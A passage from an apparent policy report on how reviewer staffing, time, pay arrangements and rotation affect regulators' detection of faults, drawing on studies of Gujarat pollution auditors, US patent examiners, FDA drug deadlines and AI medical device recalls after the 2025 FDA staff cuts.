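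The result supports the assumption that staff know which files to skip. With that knowledge, the imaginary agency that lost a fifth of its reviewers could undo half the damage. Gujarat's inspectors had some such knowledge, but it was far from complete because they had to judge a plant's pollution for the whole year from a couple of spot checks of about half an hour each.

After finding a violation, the regulator also had to get the plant to fix it. The regulator inspected one plant in September 2008, ordered it to close the following January, and was satisfied only in June 2009, after three more inspections and a second closure order. Most cases never went that far. Even after a reading more than five times the limit, the regulator took no further action about 70 percent of the time, according to the figures in the supplement. An agency that hires inspectors but nobody to pursue their findings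 may see little improvement in the products it oversees.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Gujarat's regulator is responsible for about 20,000 plants and also relies on private auditors. Under a 1996 court order, plants with high pollution potential must hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollution and sends a report to the plant and the regulator.

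Auditors had to renew their certification every two years and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could bar anyone who filed a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable, and the regulator barely read them.

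Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different way of choosing, paying and checking auditors in a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For a random half of the plants, the researchers chose the auditor by lottery and paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges visited unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements. The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors, and the same colleges took measurements at some of them near the end of the study.

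Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust from boilers, while independent measurements found that 59 percent did. Auditors also placed 73 percent of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19 percent in the independent measurements. A reading just below the limit made the client appear compliant without being suspiciously low.

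The results for all pollutants together imply roughly these shares:

| Who chose and paid the auditor | Readings over the limit, by independent measurement | Readings over the limit, according to auditors | Share of violations reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plant | 44.3% | 15.5% | 35% |
| The researchers | 38.5% | 33.1% | 86% |

If auditors never reported a violation where none existed, as the last column assumes, the new arrangement cut the miss rate from 65 percent to 14 percent. The imaginary agency did better by delegating only if the company's reviewers reported about 65 percent or more of all faults. The miss rates imply that Gujarat's auditors reported 35 percent of violations when the plants paid them and 86 percent when the researchers did.

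Some audit firms worked for both groups of plants at once, and the same firm reported more violations at plants that did not pay it than at plants that did. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with the new arrangement, mostly because the dirtiest had cut back. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) The size of this drop is uncertain because a few plants with extreme readings account for part of it. When the researchers capped those readings, the estimated drop was between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, probably because the regulator punished only severe violations.

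The main weakness is that the researchers changed four things together: who chose the auditor, how much the auditor earned, whether anyone checked the readings, and whether accuracy affected pay. They cannot say which mattered most. Auditors reported noticeably higher pollution as soon as the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that it helped. But every auditor in the new arrangement became eligible for the bonus at the same time, so the researchers had no randomized test of the bonus alone. Two years may also have been too short for plants to find ways of bribing auditors they had not chosen.

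Duflo and colleagues doubt that any one part would have worked alone. Without back-checks, for example, a plant could have secretly paid its assigned auditor.

### Fewer hours per patent application

Patent examiners do work that resembles premarket review. An examiner at the US Patent and Trademark Office receives a file, searches earlier patents and publications, and decides whether the invention is new and not obvious. This takes 19 hours on average, spread over several years. The law presumes an application is valid, so an examiner who cannot state a reason to refuse it must grant the patent.

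The patent office sets the hours an examiner gets to review an application by technical field and pay grade. Artificial intelligence is among the fields that get the most. Each promotion cuts the allotment by 10 to 15 percent because the office assumes that senior examiners work faster. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through these promotions, using more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. Supervisors usually assign applications at random within a technical group, so newly promoted examiners did not receive better applications than before.

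Patent examiners with less time searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take the most work. They also granted more patents. Between the lowest and highest grades in the study, the allotted time falls by roughly half, and the grant rate rises by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points, or 15 to 28 percent. These figures imply a starting grant rate of about two-thirds, so rejections fall by roughly 30 to 60 percent.

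The study's main weakness is that nobody knows which of the extra patents were invalid. As a check, Frakes and Wasserman used the European and Japanese patent offices, which apply similar rules and spend more on each application. After American examiners had less time, the inventions they approved were less likely to also receive patents in Europe and Japan. This suggests the extra patents were weaker on average, although a foreign office can also be wrong.

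Promotion changes an examiner's pay and seniority as well as the time allowed per application. In *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, a later study of drug patents, Frakes and Wasserman (2020) tried to rule out pay and seniority as explanations. They focused on secondary patents, which cover features such as how a patient takes the drug. After a promotion that cut an examiner's time per application, the share of that examiner's secondary patents that the European office also approved fell by about 10 percentage points. There was no such drop for patents on active ingredients, which are easier to search for and judge. The effect was also stronger when the examiner could not consult a European search report on the same invention. When the US patent office gave all examiners two more hours per application in 2010, the quality of secondary patents improved. A shortage of time explains this pattern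 better than higher pay or seniority does.

In some of their analyses of the full set of applications, Frakes and Wasserman found that examiners granted fewer patents as they gained years of experience, but that their grant rate jumped at each promotion, when the office gave them less time per application. Experience therefore seems to have lowered the grant rate, and the loss of time to have raised it. If experience had made examiners twice as fast, halving their hours would have left the miss rate unchanged, as it would for the reviewers in the simple model. The jump at each promotion suggests that the office cut their time by more than their speed had increased.

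Frakes and Wasserman argue that their findings challenge the common belief that patent quality depends on retaining examiners. An experienced examiner with too few hours may well approve more bad applications than a novice with ample time. But this depends on the patent office's rule of giving examiners less time per application as they are promoted, which most agencies do not do. Frakes and Wasserman also warn that separating the effect of experience from that of promotion is "a very challenging statistical exercise", especially in the lower grades, which examiners pass through quickly.

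Frakes and Wasserman estimated that giving examiners 50 percent more time for secondary drug patents would cost the patent office less than companies would save on later lawsuits. Cheaper generic drugs would also reach patients sooner. However, companies might develop fewer new drugs if they expected weaker patent protection, and the estimate does not show how large that loss would be.

### What carries over to AI products

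The effect of time probably carries over best to products that reach the public unless someone objects. Patent examiners who ran out of time had to grant the patent. NHTSA faces a similar situation with automated cars, because a car stays on the road until the agency's engineers have built a case against it. An FDA reviewer can put a submission on hold and ask for more evidence, so a shortage of hours there may result partly in delay. Research on the FDA's deadlines tests this more directly.

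Examiners with fewer hours did no worse on active ingredients, so more time helped only with difficult judgments. Reviewing an AI product is often like the difficult cases. For example, a reviewer can't search a database to find out which scanners are missing from a program's test images.

It is less certain how well inspectors' experience would carry over to AI. Gujarat's inspectors knew which factories to visit because a factory stays in one place and runs the same boilers for years. Knowledge of an AI model goes out of date when the developer replaces the model. Knowledge of the developer may last, such as which tests it tends to skip and how it responds to awkward questions. An agency with high turnover would lose that knowledge even if it filled every vacancy.

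The auditor experiment concerns how people respond to whoever pays them, and AI auditors would probably respond in the same way. The back-checks would be harder to copy. Two engineers can measure smoke from the same chimney ten days apart and compare their results with a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic meter, but no comparable limit exists for how often a chatbot may help with a cyberattack. Two honest teams can also get different results from the same model because they try different attacks or the developer has updated it in between. Punishing every mismatch would therefore penalize some honest auditors, but if the regulator excused mismatches, dishonest auditors could go undetected. The regulator could reduce this problem by requiring developers to keep a fixed copy of each tested version and auditors to record every test they ran.

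In all these studies, the checkers knew what they were looking for, whether a risky loan, a reading above the limit or an earlier invention. Some AI failures are similarly familiar, such as a car that passes a stopped school bus. Others involve abilities that nobody has thought to test for. Spending more hours on the standard tests will not reveal those, so the measured effects of time barely apply to them. Finding them depends more on hiring people who can invent new tests and giving those people enough access to the model.

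AI products also change faster than anything in these studies. The thrifts in the Dallas district took on their extra risk over more than two years, and the supervisor still had not rebuilt its staff when the borrowed examiners arrived. An AI developer can release several models in that time. A regulator that took two years to replace lost evaluators could miss faults in products released and withdrawn in the meantime, as well as in those still on the market.

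## Review deadlines and inspector rotation at the FDA

An FDA reviewer who is short of time can often delay an application, but Congress limited such delays for drugs in 1992. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act had companies pay for reviews and required the FDA to act on 90 percent of applications by a deadline or face funding cuts, as Harvard News Office's *FDA deadlines may compromise drug safety by rushing approvals* explains. The deadline was six months for priority drugs, which treat serious conditions or improve on existing treatments, and 12 months for the rest. Congress shortened the 12-month deadline to 10 months in 1997.

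The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 introduced fees that paid for more reviewers, which meant more hours per file, but it also set deadlines for finishing each review. Comparing drugs approved before and after the law cannot separate these effects. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) reports that 26.7% of drugs approved after the law later received a new black-box warning (the most serious kind on a drug's label) or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 21.2% of drugs approved before it. Rushed reviews could explain the increase, but so could riskier drugs or better detection of side effects.

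### Drugs approved just before the deadline

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a review deadline with other drugs it reviewed under deadlines. They reported that 14 percent of the first group later had a severe safety problem, compared with 3 percent of the second.

The FDA said it could not reproduce these numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. In July 2008, Carpenter corrected them to 15 percent of the 88 drugs approved soon before their deadlines and 5 percent of the 226 others. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that he admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings but said the FDA's records had also missed many.

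The corrected percentages amount to about 13 near-deadline drugs and 11 others, so a few errors could change the result a lot. If four of the 13 belonged in the other group, the rates would be 11 and 7 percent. The two sides also disagreed about when the FDA approved each drug. An FDA official said that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, but Carpenter and his co-authors placed only 28 percent in that group.

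The deadlines clearly changed when the FDA approved drugs. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues examined 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012). Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, its chances had fallen by a factor of nearly 12. There was no such peak before 1992. For other drugs, the peak moved from the twelfth month to the tenth when Congress moved the deadline.

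Among 337 drugs that companies submitted between 1993 and 2006, those approved in the last two months before a review deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new black-box warning later and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Withdrawals are rare, so the withdrawal figure is very uncertain. The published standard errors imply a 95 percent range of roughly 1.5 to 32 times for withdrawals and 1.2 to 8.7 times for warnings.

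Drugs approved in the last month before their deadline had been under review for longer than drugs approved early. These studies therefore test the effect of having to finish by a fixed date, not of having few review hours in total. Difficult files also take longer to review, so more of them reach the deadline, and the drugs in those files may be more dangerous however carefully the FDA reviews them.

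In the original 2008 data, drugs approved after the deadline had far fewer problems than those approved just before it, according to the Harvard News Office. If difficulty were the whole explanation, the late approvals should have had at least as many. But some companies may have used the delay to supply more evidence, so this comparison isn't conclusive.

Reviewers may also miss things in the final weeks because that is when they agree on the label with the company. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff complained that deadlines made them rush this step. Carpenter and colleagues also found that the FDA consulted its outside advisory committees less often about drugs under the deadlines. A rushed reviewer might therefore approve a useful drug but leave a warning off its label. Similarly, the label for the program that reads head scans might not tell hospitals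 that the company never tested the program on the older scanner.

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed the safety finding in *Time Enough for Safety*, writing that the 2012 data contained clear errors and that the analysis omitted obvious differences between drugs. After correcting for both, they found no robust or statistically significant link between the timing of approval and later safety problems. Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had also disputed the 2008 figures. In *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017) used an internal FDA database of 219 drugs and found that neither the timing of approval nor the number of patients in the trials predicted later problems.

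The study concluded that reviewers apparently cannot detect these problems before approval with the data they currently receive. If so, the missed faults leave no trace in the file, and hiring more reviewers would not help. But the study tested only characteristics that are easy to count, not whether a reviewer with another week would have noticed something odd in the trial results.

Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), who were not part of this dispute, followed 222 drugs approved between 2001 and 2010 for a median of nearly 12 years in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration*. They found that drugs approved near the deadline had 1.9 times other drugs' rate of later safety events. Drugs that the FDA reviewed in less than 200 days had less than half the rate of the others, which suggests that the quickest approvals were mostly easy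 cases.

| Study | Drugs | Problems counted | Near-deadline drugs compared with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, corrected figures | 314 | Black-box warnings and withdrawals | 15% against 5% |
| Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues | 337 | Black-box warnings; withdrawals | 3.3 times the odds; 6.9 times the odds |
| Schick, Miller and colleagues | 219 | Black-box warnings and withdrawals | No association found |
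| Downing and colleagues | 222 | Black-box warnings, withdrawals and FDA safety communications | 1.9 times the rate |

The last two studies can both be right. Downing and colleagues included biologic drugs, such as vaccines and antibodies, and counted FDA safety communications, which made up almost half of their events. Drugs approved near the deadline probably do have somewhat more problems later, but the true difference is likely closer to twofold than sevenfold, and applications that were harder to review may explain part of that difference.

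None of these studies tested whether more reviewers would have prevented the problems. In a quotation published by Psychiatric Times, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn argued that "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines" would keep reviews as fast without the added risk. The 2012 study supports the claim about speed. Each additional employee at the FDA's drug center was associated with a monthly approval rate about 0.1 percent higher, so 100 more would correspond to an increase of about 10 percent. But the study's main models of later safety problems did not include staffing.

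The FDA's 90-day goal for AI devices is looser because time on hold does not count. A shortage of reviewers could still push more decisions into the last days before the 90-day mark, and researchers could check whether this happened after the FDA's 2025 staff cuts.

### Approvals before holidays

Drug regulators also approve more drugs at certain times of year, even when no rule requires it. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that December accounts for 15 percent of US approvals and 21 percent of those in Europe, Japan, China and South Korea, compared with about 8 percent if approvals were spread evenly across the year. Approvals also rise before Thanksgiving in the United States but not in Asia, and before Lunar New Year in Asia but not in the United States. Fiscal-year targets cannot explain the US pattern, because the FDA's fiscal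 year ends in September. Cohen and colleagues think that officials are trying to finish pending work before holidays and the end of the year.

Drugs approved in December had about 20 percent more reported side effects than other drugs for the same disease. In years when December's share of approvals was nine percentage points higher, reports per December drug were about another 10 percent higher. That share is the closest any of these drug studies comes to a measure of workload, although Cohen and colleagues could not see how many applications were waiting.

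Popular drugs generate more reports because more people take them, but the US result held after the researchers adjusted for sales and use. Drugs approved in December were also no more novel than others. The researchers also checked whether companies timed their riskiest applications to come due in December, and found that drugs due then had no more side effects than the rest.

That last result also counts somewhat against the idea that rushing causes the harm. Drugs due in December should be more likely to get a December review, so if those reviews were careless, the drugs due then should have had more side effects. They did not. This may be because many drugs miss their due month, but the drugs approved in December may also differ in some way the researchers could not measure.

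Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews cause at least 1,400 deaths a year in the United States and Europe. They assume that the drugs would have won approval without the rush, but with better labels and doses, and that every extra reported death was real and caused by the drug. Doctors and companies report deaths that they only suspect a drug caused, so the true number could be much lower, though many deaths also go unreported. The estimate also leaves out patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner.

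One proposal is to re-examine December approvals in January, before the drugs go on sale. This would move some of the work to a quieter month without requiring more staff. An agency that tests AI models has less control over its calendar if several developers release models in the same few weeks.

### Urgent products may be riskier anyway

FDA officials Schick, Miller and colleagues found that priority drugs, which get shorter reviews, were 3.5 times as likely as other drugs to receive a black-box warning after approval. The shorter reviews could be the cause, but priority drugs also treat serious conditions, and the officials argued that doctors accept more risk in such cases (Mezher 2017, *FDA Officials*). Some of the later warnings may therefore concern drugs whose greater risk the FDA had knowingly accepted.

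Medical devices help to separate the effect of a hurried review from the risk of the product itself, because the FDA sorts them into three classes by risk. Rita Redberg and colleagues studied 230 devices in Class III, the highest-risk class, which includes pacemakers. The FDA approved these devices from 2005 to 2015. *Priority reviews for class III devices increase likelihood of recalls, study finds* (Mezher, 2020) reports that companies recalled 62 percent of the 29 devices with a priority review, compared with 30 percent of the 201 others. Recalls of the priority devices also came a median of 6.5 months sooner.

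But the priority reviews took longer, with a median of 21 months compared with 14, so shorter reviews cannot explain the higher recall rate. The FDA says that such devices are often more complex and raise new scientific questions, which would explain both the long reviews and the recalls. The reviewers may still have had too little time for these devices, since a review's length in months does not measure the hours spent on it.

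Urgency is a weaker explanation for the near-deadline results. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues adjusted for priority status and found about the same pattern in warnings, withdrawals and safety alerts for priority and standard drugs. Urgent products are probably riskier, but that alone would not make a drug approved in the tenth month more dangerous than one approved in the thirteenth.

### When the same investigator returns

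Assigning a new inspector to a plant can improve detection. George Ball, Enno Siemsen and Rachna Shah matched 4,767 FDA inspections of medical device plants with 2,863 recalls over seven years. According to Design World's *Medical Device Recall Rates Linked To Frequency Of FDA Inspector Rotations* (2017), inspection results predicted later recalls only if the inspector was new to the plant. The risk of a later recall was 21 percent higher after an inspector's second inspection of the same plant and 57 percent higher after the third.

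Siemsen suggested that managers get to know the investigator and relax their standards. The investigator may also stop looking at parts of the plant that seemed fine on the last visit. Either could happen without anyone acting dishonestly.

Other explanations are possible. The FDA chooses which plants to inspect by risk, so plants that an investigator visits three times may have had more problems to begin with. An investigator who knows a plant well might also press it to recall faulty products, in which case more recalls would mean better detection. But neither explains why later inspections stopped predicting recalls. If familiar investigators were finding more faults, their reports should have predicted recalls better.

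The researchers estimated that rotating investigators would prevent about 100 device recalls a year, a fifth of the total, and add $800,000 to the FDA's travel costs, or about $8,000 for each recall avoided. The estimate assumes that repeat visits by the same investigator cause the extra recalls. The benefit would be smaller if the FDA had sent investigators back to plants that were already worse, but rotation could still be cheap if it prevented far fewer recalls.

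Rotation keeps an investigator's experience in the agency, and the plant gets a new investigator who has inspected many others. When an investigator resigns, the agency loses that experience, and the replacement may never have inspected a plant alone. In the simple model, a novice missed nearly twice as many faults as an experienced reviewer given the same hours. For turnover to improve detection, a newcomer's lack of ties to the managers would have to make up for a difference like this.

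| Who makes the next visit | Knowledge of this plant | Experience of other plants | Ties to its managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same investigator | High | High | Growing |
| An experienced colleague | From the file only | High | None |
| A new hire after a resignation | From the file only | Little or none | None |

Ball and colleagues' result favors the second row over the first. It gives no reason to prefer the third, and the loss of experienced supervisors in the Dallas thrift district suggests that new hires can do much worse. An agency can also recover some of the lost knowledge of a plant by keeping good records or having the previous investigator brief the next one.

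Rotation also requires enough staff. An agency needs at least two people who can inspect a plant to avoid sending the same person twice in a row, and a different person for every visit if no one is ever to return. But rotation is not enough if the checker depends on the company for money. Gujarat's pollution auditors also had to rotate, yet they left most violations unreported when the plants paid them.

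The result should carry over partly to AI evaluators, who also work repeatedly with the same few companies. A developer's staff could learn which tests a particular evaluator prefers, and the evaluator could come to trust their explanations. But a device plant changes slowly, so a new investigator can learn much of what matters from earlier reports, while an AI evaluator who must test a new model within weeks may depend more on knowing the developer's tools and past mistakes. A team could keep one experienced member and replace the leader each time, though nobody has tested this arrangement on AI products.

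### Lawsuits instead of review

A regulator with too few reviewers could also review fewer kinds of product and rely on the threat of lawsuits to make companies careful. The strongest evidence for this approach comes from *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025), which compares devices that the FDA moved to a class with lighter rules to similar devices that it did not move.

Class III devices generally need approval based on clinical evidence, and Class II devices usually need 510(k) clearance. For most Class I devices, the company only has to register its facility. When the FDA moved 12 device types from Class III to Class II, reports of serious harm did not change consistently, although hospitalizations may have risen. When it moved devices from Class II to Class I, which ended their premarket review, reported hospitalizations fell by 61 to 71 percent relative to comparison devices. Deaths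 appeared to fall too, but that estimate is less certain because there had been only about 0.2 a year per device type.

Rogers attributes this to the protection that FDA clearance used to give companies in court. In the 1990s, a company with a cleared Class II device could often defeat a lawsuit by showing that it had complied with the agency's requirements. It lost that defense when its device moved to Class I, so a fault could cost it more. In the earlier example, a company skipped a $300,000 safety test after the agency's staff cut. It would run the test if it expected to pay more than about $40,000 in damages whenever the reviewer missed the omission.

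Two of Rogers's findings support this account. Safety improved more at large companies than at small ones, which can go bankrupt before paying all they owe. When the FDA stopped reviewing another group of devices in 2015, after their makers had lost the legal defense, safety did not improve. It did not detectably worsen either, so review had apparently prevented little harm from those devices.

The main doubt is about the data. In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, a response to an earlier version of the study, Fiedler pointed out that the FDA's database of device reports was expanding when many of the Class II devices moved. The database began to include reports from hospitals in 1991, distributors in 1993 and manufacturers in 1996. Few reports existed from before the change, so similar trends in those years are weak evidence that the two groups of devices were comparable.

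Rogers replies that companies face strict enforcement if they fail to report serious harm, and that the 2015 result is evidence against a change in reporting. For the 15 device types with suitable insurance data, he also found a similar decline after adjusting for how often doctors used the devices. But the 2015 result is also consistent with Fiedler's concern, because the database was well established by then and no improvement appeared. The evidence that ending review did little harm is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made these devices safer.

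The FDA had also selected these devices partly because they had caused few serious problems. Rogers found that moving a device type to a lighter class tended to make it less safe if the type was new and safer if it was old. The estimated effect changed from harmful to beneficial at about 30 years on the market for moves from Class III to Class II, and at about 63 years for moves from Class II to Class I. Most AI products are far younger than either age. An update can also introduce new kinds of failure into an old product, so age may be a poor guide for software.

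Liability also deters a company less when it could cause more harm than it can pay for. Rogers suggests requiring small device makers to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to check their safety. A large AI developer would be in a similar position if its model could cause damage worth more than the whole company. Its insurer would then need technical staff to judge the risk, and might have to hire them from the same small pool as the regulator.

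Lawsuits also depend on someone discovering what caused the harm. If the scan-reading program misses a bleed, the patient may never learn of the error, so the company may never face a claim.

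## AI-enabled medical devices: recall records and the FDA staff cuts of 2025

Manufacturers discover most of the faults that lead to device recalls. FDA staff identified the problem in only 4 percent of the recalls that GAO counted, or about 29 a year, in a market of more than 190,000 different devices.

A loss of FDA staff could therefore do harm while hardly changing the number of recalls. If FDA staff found half as many faults and manufacturers found as many as before, total recalls would fall by only 2 percent. But the faults that FDA staff find may include some that a manufacturer failed to report, such as the burns from the warming blanket.

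### Checks that FDA staff skip

FDA officials told GAO that they often have too few staff to oversee recalls. They often do not read manufacturers' status reports on how many customers have responded and how much of the product has been returned. They also skip visits to hospitals and distributors to check that the warning arrived and that people acted on it. Instead, they assign staff to recalls of the most dangerous products and to the first steps of each recall, such as deciding how serious it is.

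The FDA's data fit this account. The average time to classify the most serious recalls fell from 45 business days in 2020 to 32 in 2024. The agency has done worse at the last step, closing the recall, which it does once it is satisfied that the manufacturer has made all reasonable efforts to fix or remove the device. It aims to do so within three months of the manufacturer finishing, but it missed this goal in 74 percent of the recalls it closed, compared with 51 percent in 2005 to 2009.

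If the device is already fixed, closing the recall late is mainly a paperwork problem. Skipping the checks matters more, because the first correction may not be enough. In 2022 the maker of the silicone breathing tube only advised customers on what to do if the tube blocked an airway. By July 2024, when it told them to stop using the tube, it had received 77 complaints, some about deaths. GAO does not attribute the delay to staffing.

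For AI software, a status report can show how many hospitals have installed the corrected version. If nobody at the FDA reads the report, many hospitals could still be running the faulty version without the agency knowing.

The same office handles both recalls and inspections. Officials said that time spent on recalls reduces the number of routine inspections they can do, so a shortage of recall staff can also reduce the number of factories inspected.

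In late 2024 this office started hiring three more people for recall work and arranged for a contractor as a fourth. The federal hiring freeze of early 2025 stopped the hiring, and the office lost the contractor too. Officials now consider the FDA's workforce plan for 2023 to 2027 obsolete, and the agency has not worked out how many recall staff it needs. The health department, which oversees the FDA, agreed with GAO that the agency should work out that number.

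New legal powers would not end the staff shortage. FDA officials told GAO they might lack the staff to use more authority over manufacturers' recall plans. But the power to require clearer warning letters could save some of the time they now spend negotiating.

### Recalls of AI devices

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee, Kramer and colleagues looked up 950 AI devices in the FDA's recall database. Companies had recalled 60 of them (6.3 percent), some more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. A recall that covered several devices was counted once for each device. Of the 182, 109 involved diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 involved devices that worked slowly or stopped working.

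Companies began 43 percent of these recalls within a year of the device's clearance, about double the share for all 510(k) devices. Some of this difference could arise because many AI devices are too new to have had a later recall. Using a method that allows for short follow-up, Lee and colleagues estimated that 3.4 percent of AI devices have a recall within one year, 6.5 percent within three years and 8.2 percent within five. About two-fifths of the five-year risk therefore falls in the first year. A fault that appears so soon was probably already in the product when the FDA cleared it, although an early update could also have introduced it.

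Missing clinical validation may be part of the reason. Clinical validation tests a device on data from real patients, either stored records or new cases. After adjusting for company type, clearance period and medical specialty, Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 percent range 1.6 to 4.7).

A later study makes this link look less certain. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 AI devices, of which companies had recalled 43. The recall rate was 7.8 percent for devices without a clinical study and 2.6 percent for those with one. The gap shrank when the researchers accounted for other device features. For a typical radiology device that combines software and hardware, they estimated the chance of a recall within a year at 4.9 percent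 without a clinical study and 3.7 percent with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlap widely. Their method shrinks weak effects to avoid false alarms, so it may understate the difference.

Hardware made a bigger difference. Companies had recalled 12.1 percent of the devices that combine software with hardware, but only 2.1 percent of software-only devices. A scanner with built-in AI can have a mechanical or electrical fault like any other scanner, so some recalls of AI devices have nothing to do with AI.

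*Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng et al., 2025) examined the causes of 162 recalls among 878 AI devices. Software caused 46 percent of them, compared with 9 percent for other 510(k) devices. Most of the software problems were design errors. Changes to the product or its manufacture, including software updates, caused only 7 percent. Manufacturers were still investigating another 23 percent, possibly because the recalls were recent or the causes were hard to find. Manufacturers determine the cause of a recall, and the FDA checks that their reasoning makes sense.

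A design error exists before the product goes on sale, so a reviewer could in principle catch it. But 510(k) submissions usually contain no tests on patients, so a larger staff working under the same rules might still clear many of the same devices. Requiring clinical validation would give reviewers better evidence, but they would need more time to read it.

Even good premarket evidence may not reveal which devices will fail. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls of high-risk medical devices* describes a study of high-risk devices used for treatment, more than a third of which had serious recalls. In that study, few features of the devices, their clinical evidence or their route to approval consistently predicted these recalls. If the same is true of AI devices, staff who look for faults after release may prevent more harm than extra premarket reviewers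 would.

### Faults that never become recalls

A high recall rate does not mean that reviewers did a poor job. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) compared 510(k) devices with those that had passed premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review. Devices with the stricter review had 2.7 times the rate of recalls and 7.3 times the rate of the most serious recalls, probably because the FDA reserves this review for the riskiest devices, such as pacemakers, whose failures are more dangerous and easier to notice.

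Lee and colleagues found that publicly traded companies made 53 percent of AI devices but accounted for 92 percent of the recalls. The researchers suggest that investors may press these companies to launch products too quickly. But large companies may also have more customers to report faults and more staff to investigate them, so their higher recall rate may partly reflect better detection.

Some corrections never enter the recall database. Lee and colleagues could not count software updates that companies had not labeled as recalls. A company that updates its product every few weeks could fix a dangerous error in one of these updates, and researchers who use recall data would not learn of the error.

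Adverse event reports fill few of these gaps. Ren and colleagues searched the FDA's database of these reports and the safety notices that manufacturers issued in 18 European countries. They found neither for 22 of the 43 recalled devices, and only 14 had a report in the FDA's database. They matched devices by name and may have missed some reports. Still, FDA analysts probably had no reports on many of the recalled devices, so hiring more analysts would not have helped find those faults.

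The reports that do arrive can be too late or too vague to be useful. According to GAO, the FDA has recognized that companies and hospitals file many device reports late or incomplete and never file others. Ren and colleagues found 18 AI devices with reports that contained too little information to classify the problem, and companies had recalled half of these devices. In a 2024 study, Handley, Krevat and colleagues read 429 reports about AI devices and could not tell whether the AI had contributed to the problem in about a third of them. An analyst would have to contact the hospital or manufacturer to find out, which takes more staff time than reading a complete report.

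The share of AI devices with a serious fault is therefore probably higher than the 6.3 percent that have been recalled, even though some recalls were over minor problems. Nobody knows how many more faults there are, so the miss rate of FDA review for AI devices can't be calculated.

### Which staff the FDA lost

In February 2025 the Trump administration dismissed hundreds of FDA employees, including reviewers at the agency's device center, which had more than 2,000 staff. It chose probationary employees, who have less legal protection against dismissal and are mostly in their first or second year of government service or have recently changed posts. The cuts affected AI in particular because the FDA had recently been hiring AI specialists.

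The dismissals reduced the teams that regulate AI and digital health products, according to Fierce Biotech's *Trump administration layoffs hit FDA's device center* (2025). Those dismissed included AI researchers and scientists with doctorates who helped evaluate imaging devices. About 20 worked in the office that reviews neurological devices, including brain-computer implants. The head of the FDA's center for digital health had also left recently.

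AdvaMed, a trade association of device manufacturers, warned that the FDA would have to assign AI products to reviewers without the right expertise. It expected these reviewers to be slower and sometimes too cautious, and so to wrongly delay more products. But reviewers who don't know a technology may also miss its faults, and manufacturers have less reason to complain about missed faults.

About a week later, the FDA began asking laid-off staff to return. A device reviewer quoted in *FDA rehires some laid-off staff, though some fear lasting damage to trust* (Al-Faruque, 2025) said that "many or most" of the device center's reviewers seemed to have been asked back. The reviewer thought companies had pressed for this because their fees paid many of the salaries. The FDA did not disclose how many people it had asked to return. Some of those people already had job interviews with device companies.

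A second round of cuts in April fell mainly on regulatory, administrative and communications staff. Most of them did not evaluate products, but the technical staff depended on them. According to the trade publication MedTech Dive, investigators returned from inspections with thousands of dollars in travel costs on their credit cards because nobody was left to process their expenses. From February to April they also needed approval for each trip.

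MedTech Dive, citing federal personnel data, reported that the FDA lost more than 4,400 people, about 21 percent of its workforce, between September 2024 and January 2026. In the simple model, losing a fifth of the reviewers raised the miss rate from 20 to 28 percent. But the 21 percent figure covers the whole agency, and the share of device reviewers lost could be much smaller or larger. The device center usually gives its headcount in its annual report but left it out in 2025, and the health department did not provide it when MedTech Dive asked.

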